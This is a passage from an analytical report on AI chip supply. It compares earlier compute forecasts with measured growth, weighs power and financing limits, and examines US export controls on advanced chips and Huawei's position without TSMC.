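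A shortage of EUV tools can also slow growth well before AI uses most of them. TD Cowen estimates that TSMC needs about 45 tools in 2027, seven more than it may get. Those seven could make about 4 million exposures a year at Patel's speed, enough for the logic wafers in 3.5 gigawatts of Rubin GPUs. If TSMC has factory space ready for the tools, their late arrival could reduce its AI chip output as early as 2028.

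## Forecasts of AI compute compared with measured growth

Two older forecasts of chip supply can already be checked, while Patel's lithography ceiling can't be tested before 2030. Epoch AI published one in August 2024. The other supports *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. Both groups of forecasters expected packaging and memory to limit chip production before wafers did.

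### Epoch AI's forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines whether the compute used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI considered limits from electricity, chips, training data and communication delays, and expected electricity to be the tightest, followed by chips.

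Epoch AI estimated that the world produced 100,000 to 330,000 advanced wafers a month and assumed this would grow by 5% to 20% a year. It allocated about a fifth of these wafers to data-centre GPUs. It assumed GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, roughly the pace at which packaging and HBM capacity were expanding. It then calculated how many chips an AI laboratory with 10% to 40% of the world's supply could use for a single training run, assuming the laboratory used about 80% of its chips for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

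That is about five times the roughly 20 million needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, the size implied by the fourfold trend. If the laboratory had a quarter of the world's chips, there would be 100 ÷ (0.25 × 0.8) = 500 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to grow by 90% a year to reach 500 million by the end of 2030. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

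TSMC's packaging capacity grew faster than the company had announced. In 2024 TSMC planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026, which would have taken it from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 54,000 a year later. It reached 65,000 to 75,000, near the top of Epoch AI's range. TSMC now expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year on average from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce.

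The forecast was less accurate about wafers. Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected in 2024 would take about 5% of TSMC's N5 capacity. It considered that Nvidia might outbid Apple and Qualcomm and take over the most advanced nodes, but left this out of its main estimate. Two years later, AI accounted for more than half of TSMC's N3 wafers.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

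Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Dean got this rate by multiplying the expected yearly growth in computing power per unit of chip area (1.35-fold, as in the past) by the expected yearly growth in the total area of AI chips (1.65-fold).

Dean based the second growth rate on packaging and memory. Dean expected the capacity for each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. Packaging capacity grew 1.9-fold in 2025, close to the doubling Dean expected.

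The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's later estimates, in H100-equivalents. The power estimate comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

| | Dean | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New chips in 2023 | 2 million | 1.3 million (Nvidia and Google only) |
| New chips in 2024 | 5 million | about 5 million |
| New chips in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million |
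| Total at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | more than 10 GW |

Dean's total for 2025 was only about 10% too low, partly because an overestimate of how many chips already existed offset an underestimate of how fast the number would grow. The growth error will matter more over time. Dean expected 25 million new H100-equivalents in 2026, but growth at the 2.5-fold rate that Epoch AI has measured since 2024 would give about 33 million. Dean also expected Nvidia's Rubin to equal six H100s, but it equals nearly nine. Spending is also about a year ahead of the forecast. Dean predicted $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI expects the annual rate to approach $1 trillion in 2026.

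Dean was accurate about the total number of wafers but missed the 2026 shortage at N3. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and that their share would stay below about 40% in 2027 even if production doubled every year. Doubling from 3% gives 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate. But Dean treated N5 and N3 as one pool and expected wafer supply to slow chip production only after 2027. N3 ran short in 2026, after Nvidia, Google and Amazon had all moved to it.

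### Two estimates of growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 90% interval was 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the analysis. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If *g* is the growth factor per year, the doubling time in months is

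$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

which gives 7 months for 3.3 and 9 months for 2.5.

This looks like a slowdown during 2026, but most of the difference comes from the starting dates. The January estimate describes total capacity, yet Epoch AI fitted it to quarterly sales as well, as explained by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. It includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives an average of

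$$(6 \times 2.5 \times 2.5)^{1/3} \approx 3.3$$

The two estimates therefore describe much the same history.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and Google together sold about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later. Its estimates for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024 and add another 232,000 for the first quarter of that year. If Epoch AI included these three companies in its trend, the wider coverage made growth since 2022 look slightly faster than it was.

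Growth in AI compute has clearly slowed since 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026, when the last quarter in the data ended.

Growth measured while chips are getting no faster can be a misleading guide to the longer-term rate. Suppose Nvidia sells 75% more chips every year. In the first year, the new chips are no faster than the old ones, so the computing power it sells grows 1.75-fold. In the second year, it switches completely from the B200 to Rubin, which is 3.5 times as fast, and computing power grows about sixfold. The average is 3.3-fold a year, which is far from the growth in either year. Broadcom's TPU shipments showed a milder version of this effect in the third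 quarter of 2026, when a shift to newer models made their total computing power grow faster than the number of chips.

The total stock of chips responds only gradually to a change in sales. If companies bought 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and buy 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock grows from 20 million to about 53 million, or 2.7-fold. Li's estimate that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year fits this well.

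### What the two rates imply for 2030

A difference between 2.5 and 3.3 seems small, but it compounds. The table starts from 13 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025.

| Year | New H100-equivalents at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 million | 43 million |
| 2027 | 81 million | 142 million |
| 2028 | 203 million | 467 million |
| 2029 | 508 million | 1.5 billion |
| 2030 | 1.3 billion | 5.1 billion |

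By 2030, annual sales would be four times as large at the faster rate as at the slower one. The world's total stock would be about 2.1 billion H100-equivalents at the slower rate and 7.3 billion at the faster one. In 2029, even the slower rate would take the stock past the 500 million implied by Epoch AI's 2024 median.

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year equals about 620 million H100-equivalents if all the chips are Rubins. To sell 1.3 billion in 2030, designers would have to roughly double the computing power per wafer, which is plausible. Selling 5.1 billion would take about eight times as much computing power per wafer, or far more wafers than Patel expects. The older growth rate of 3.3 is therefore a poor guide to 2030, even though Epoch AI's estimate of past growth was sound.

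Longer-term limits are too high to help choose between the two growth rates. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, argue that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that cumulative compute will exceed 10³⁶ operations by 2034. Even if growth stayed at 3.3-fold until then and every chip ran constantly at its rated 8-bit speed, the total would be about a twentieth of that limit.

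### Why electricity wasn't the tightest limit in 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that electricity was more likely than chips to limit the growth of AI compute, partly because it assumed that power companies would keep to their existing plans. It estimated that American data centres could have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Patel expected the United States to add 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 alone, so the estimate for 2030 now looks much too low.

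The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, faster than TSMC can build a factory. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. Together, these trends imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites is growing about 1.4-fold a year.

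Buyers can afford new power plants. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $17,000 for the H100s that a kilowatt could run. Connecting plants and data centres to the grid is harder. New transmission lines take about ten years, and projects in the United States were waiting an average of five years for a connection. A company can avoid some of this delay by generating electricity on site, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build.

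Shortages of memory, wafers and packaging suggest that the supply of chips limited total AI compute in 2026 more than electricity did. If electricity had been the main limit, customers would probably have postponed deliveries and unsold chips would have piled up, but Nvidia's inventory grew only in line with its sales through July. Customers could have stored the chips themselves, but the cloud company CoreWeave said that its installation time fell from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. Broadcom warned of delays from unfinished data centres, but this is weaker evidence than the shortages.

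Electricity could become a tighter limit later. If computing power per watt keeps growing 1.4-fold a year from Rubin's level, the chips sold in 2030 would need around 100 gigawatts at the 2.5-fold rate and 400 gigawatts at the 3.3-fold rate. For comparison, American power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

### How long money can keep up

The largest cloud companies have so far paid for most of their AI data centres with cash from their businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. Amazon's capital spending had already exceeded its operating cash flow by September.

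Companies can continue like this for a while, because they have large reserves and lenders are willing to finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading laboratories. The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article introducing a discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies have far less cash of their own than Amazon or Google, so both views can be right about different companies. Worldwide, chip suppliers had sold out in 2026, so buyers still had more money than they could spend on chips.

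The measured growth in AI compute becomes much harder to sustain by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year and that the big cloud companies' spending grows by about 70% a year. Together, these rates imply that new computing power grows 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), slightly less than the measured 2.5-fold. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth would require spending to grow 1.9-fold a year, from about $1 trillion in 2026 to nearly $14 trillion in 2030, or roughly an eighth of the world economy's current annual output. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would require more than $40 trillion in 2030.

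Neither sum seems possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would still grow, but much more slowly.

In-house chips could help if money became the limit. A TPU costs Google about a third of what Nvidia charges for the same computing power. If every buyer got that price, the same chip budget would buy three times as much computing power. But this gain would come only once, and it would equal about 14 months of growth at a 2.5-fold annual rate. Cheaper chips also wouldn't reduce the cost of buildings and power equipment.

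Investors' caution can slow growth before the money runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies increase their investment in steps and check the results of each step before taking the next. If each step is a tenfold increase and takes a year, investment can grow tenfold a year, but if each step takes three years because companies must first build data centres and chip factories, it can grow only about 2.2-fold a year.

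### How leading laboratories outgrow the total

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. A laboratory can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chips produced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five leading developers used at the end of 2025.

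| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running, depending on how long installation takes. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of the running chips. Other companies used the rest for purposes including open models, image generation, biology and social media recommendations.

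If a group of laboratories has a share *s* of the world's compute and grows by a factor *g* each year while the total grows by a factor *w*, then after *t* years its share is

$$s \times \left(\frac{g}{w}\right)^t$$

In an example from Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20% of total AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in three years, at the end of 2028. Once they have nearly all the compute, their growth has to fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the same as the total. AI progress could therefore slow somewhat even if growth in chip production did not.

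This calculation depends heavily on the laboratories' growth rate. If they grew threefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need almost eight years to reach 80%. Recent spending supports both assumptions. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, so if Anthropic paid higher rents, its computing power may have grown more slowly than its spending.

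Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built for its own models. The deal increases Anthropic's compute by 25% of its end-2025 level using chips that already exist. Rapid growth in one laboratory's compute is therefore weak evidence that chip supply is growing equally fast.

Dean forecast that the leading company would have about 9% of a total of 18 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or 1.6 million. That figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Dean expected the leading company's share to reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027.

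### Better algorithms and the need for compute

Both forecasts linked chip supply to ever larger training runs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reason to doubt that link. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure covers both initial training and reinforcement learning, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

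A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with those in the forecasts. Dean expected the leading company to train a model with 40 times as many operations between July 2025 and February 2026. About 15,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would equal little more than 1% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

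AI laboratories use most of their compute for purposes other than final training runs. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage can therefore slow progress by limiting how many ideas researchers can test, even when each finished model is fairly cheap to train.

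Outside researchers have tried to measure how much algorithms contribute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of ability, even if they took different tests. The researchers compared this scale with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to train a model of the same ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ in 2024.

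If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the two effects together would equal a 24-fold increase. Algorithms would then account for ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or 56%, of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Their true share may be larger. Kaplan says that outside estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the estimates for newer models are the most inflated, the calculation overstates the growth in compute and understates the share due to better algorithms.

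Other estimates of yearly efficiency gains start at about threefold, for initial training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest, between 16-fold and 60-fold. These highest figures measure how fast the compute needed to match an ability that another model already has is falling. Matching an ability is probably easier than reaching it first, because developers can learn from the stronger model's answers.

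Algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model AI agents' progress on the assumption that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would hold back both. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

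$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

Under this model, a laboratory with half the research compute and the same researchers would make progress 27% more slowly. If its research compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold, its pace of progress would increase by 51% a year instead of 71%. The exponents are assumptions, and AI systems that do more of the research would add to the labour input. But unless compute matters much less than the model assumes, a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress, though by less than it slows compute growth.

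## Export controls and the governance of chip supply

Some researchers see the concentration of chip manufacturing as a way for governments to control AI. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them, and engineers can change employers, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues made this argument at length in 2024. In Akimitsu's summary, computing power is easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Large data centres need power and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Suppliers can refuse to sell to a particular buyer, and officials can count chips and look up their speeds.

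Sastry and colleagues described how governments could use control over the chip supply to find out who is developing powerful AI, direct compute towards some users and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. US export controls on China mostly serve the second purpose.

### How concentrated each step is

Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It adds up the squares of all market shares:

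$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. The largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has about 57% of its market. If the other two makers have 22% and 21%, the index is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, which matches Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

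| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV tools | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Akimitsu gives no company-level index for the most advanced logic chips, but puts Taiwan's share of their production at 92%.

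The index doesn't show which governments can restrict supply. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three HBM makers are South Korean. The United States restricts their exports by claiming authority over foreign products that depend on American technology, and by persuading allies to adopt similar rules. China can also restrict supply. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but China as dominant in critical raw materials. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

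### The rule on H200 exports

In January 2026 the United States made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Until then, officials had presumed that they would deny any application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they review each one individually. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

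The rule covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The H200 has a total processing performance of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips are far above the processing performance limit.

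An exporter must also certify that its exports will not cause "any delay in fulfilling any existing or new orders" from US customers for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must certify that foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users with similar or better chips "will not be diverted" to the exports, and that the computing power it exports to China is at most half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. To export 600,000 H200s, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.2 million to users in the United States.

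Other conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and no military user may have access. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep using its software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against the sales. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

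So far China has received few H200 chips. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, Beijing had introduced its own case-by-case import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that buyers had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips each but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Yet the American licences reportedly allow the chips to operate only inside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so it is one of the few places where the chips could satisfy both governments.

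Nvidia stopped the shipments in November. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October but had no plans to ship more (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason. The rule is still in force.

The same article cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. At $25,000 each, roughly what Nvidia has charged for this generation, they would be worth $15 billion, or six times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

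### What 600,000 H200s cost American customers

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using estimates of component use to check the supply condition. The first step is to work out the inputs used to make the exported chips. With the yields and package sizes used earlier, 600,000 H200s take about 13,800 logic wafers, 21,300 packaging wafers and 85 million gigabytes of HBM. The logic wafers are about 0.6% of a year's production on TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, while the packaging wafers are about 2% of its packaging capacity and the HBM is about 2% of world demand in 2026.

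What Nvidia could have made for American customers with the same inputs depends on which input limits production. The table covers one shortage at a time, with every other input assumed to be plentiful. It is also based on the assumptions that a Rubin package is the same size as a B200's and that TSMC can convert the older packaging lines that the H200 uses.

| Scarce input | H200s' use of it | What Nvidia could make instead | Loss in H100-equivalents |
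|---|---|---|---|
| 5-nanometre wafers | 13,800 | 300,000 B300s | 750,000 |
| Packaging | 21,300 wafers | 290,000 Rubins | 2.5 million |
| HBM | 85 million GB | 220,000 Rubins | 1.9 million |
| 3-nanometre wafers | None | Nothing | 0 |

China would receive 600,000 H100-equivalents in every case. If 3-nanometre wafers are the only scarce input, American customers lose nothing, because the H200 uses an older process. If memory is scarce, they lose about three times as much computing power as China gains. (The HBM row allows for the extra wafer area that Rubin's HBM4 needs for each bit.)

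Memory and 3-nanometre wafers were both scarce in 2026. Nvidia had the largest wafer allocation and was reportedly moving to thinner memory stacks, so memory probably limited its output more than wafers did. If so, new H200s for China would have come partly at the expense of Rubin GPUs for American customers.

The rule's foundry provision wouldn't necessarily cover this, since memory makers aren't normally called foundries, but its condition about delayed orders would. Nvidia's customers want more than it can make, so a strict reading of that condition would rule out almost any new H200 that uses a scarce input. The H200s in Hong Kong take up no further capacity, though American customers might still want to buy them.

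Outsiders can't easily tell whether the bureau read the condition that strictly. The bureau says it will routinely check exporters' certifications. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

### Huawei without TSMC

The United States has also tried to limit the chips that China can make itself. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on HBM. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, shows how well a company can do without normal access to TSMC or the three memory makers.

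Huawei's main foundry is SMIC, a Chinese company that can't buy EUV tools. SMIC prints its finest patterns with older lithography machines in several exposures, which is slower and lowers yields. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC's N3P, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to get better yields from SMIC. The 950 is about half as fast with 8-bit numbers as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

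Memory limits Huawei's output even more than logic does. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates that Huawei will still rely on foreign memory that year or make chips without HBM.

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
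| Slower memory instead of HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips have as much computing power as about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output would be just over 0.5% of Nvidia's.

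Epoch AI separates this last gap into two factors:

$$\text{gap in compute} = \text{gap in usable HBM} \times \text{gap in compute per gigabyte}$$

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, but it expects Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to ninefold, so the total gap would still be about 100-fold. Huawei's output in 2028 would therefore be about 1% of Nvidia's in computing power, but about 3% in memory bandwidth. Since token generation depends mainly on bandwidth, comparing the chips in H100-equivalents understates how useful Huawei's are for inference.

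The HBM controls therefore seem to have worked, with a delay. Half of Huawei's chips this year have no HBM, which is hard to explain if the company could buy it freely. The stockpile shows that buyers can delay the effect of controls that are announced in advance or are otherwise predictable.

Weak software also holds Huawei back. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with the help of Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented. But DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make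 in 2026.

Huawei's own site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger's computers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, more than six times as much as a data centre full of Rubin GPUs would need. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters less there than it would in the United States.

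Epoch AI made these estimates largely from satellite images and public documents, which supports the claim that large data centres are detectable. It could see buildings and cooling towers, but it had to infer which chips were inside and how many racks were full.

### Chips that reach China by other routes

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Smugglers avoid accurate customs declarations, so China's true share may be somewhat higher.

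There is good evidence of smuggling but little agreement on its scale. A teardown of Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, revealed logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies probably bought some of the HBM while that was still legal, but Epoch AI concludes that Huawei both stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of wafers and memory. It doubts that smuggling could close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

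Complete servers may matter more than components. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips. The article doesn't describe these signs, and they wouldn't prove smuggling, because a Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in another country.

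The United States has tried to close that route too. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries already needed a licence to receive advanced chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with a total processing performance above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

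The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. Kress replied that other customers were waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. If so, while the shortage lasts, the rule will move chips from data centres that serve Chinese companies to those that serve others, without reducing the world's supply of AI compute or costing Nvidia much.

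### More designers, same foundry

In-house chips make compute harder to count. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, but a company that designs chips for its own data centres doesn't have to report how many it installs. Epoch AI therefore has to infer the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue.

In-house chips also make chip design less concentrated. Nvidia's share of AI chip revenue is about 86%, which contributes 7,396 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. Measured by computing power, its share is closer to 60%, which contributes 3,600. A government that could once learn most of what it needed from Nvidia now has to deal with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and others.

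But nearly all these designers still need TSMC, and the United States requires foundries to screen the chips they make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, unless its designer has approved or authorised status or they can show otherwise. Authorised designers face additional checks and quarterly reporting, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers' approval applications to 31 December 2026. The November rule narrows the ways manufacturers can clear other designers' chips.

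Export controls enforced at the foundry would work as well with twenty chip designers as with two, provided the foundry knows who its real customer is. Even this single checkpoint can fail, as it did when TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's 910C.

The number of owners matters more than the number of designers once chips leave the factory. Ownership is fairly concentrated for now. Four or five customers have accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI (2026). When Google kept all its TPUs, officials could assume that the chips were in Google's buildings. Google now sells TPUs, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium from late 2027, so more private companies will own chips that they could resell or rent out.

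Rules written around Nvidia's products can also fit in-house chips badly. Trainium3 is just under the H200 rule's limit on total processing performance, at about 20,200, and well under its limit on bandwidth, at 4,900 gigabytes per second. But the rule covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States in January 2026. Amazon was renting out Trainium3 by then but not selling it, and it's unclear whether renting counts. Chips that use only SRAM for memory avoid the HBM controls, but limits on processing performance can still apply to them.

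### Taiwan and China's rival supply chain

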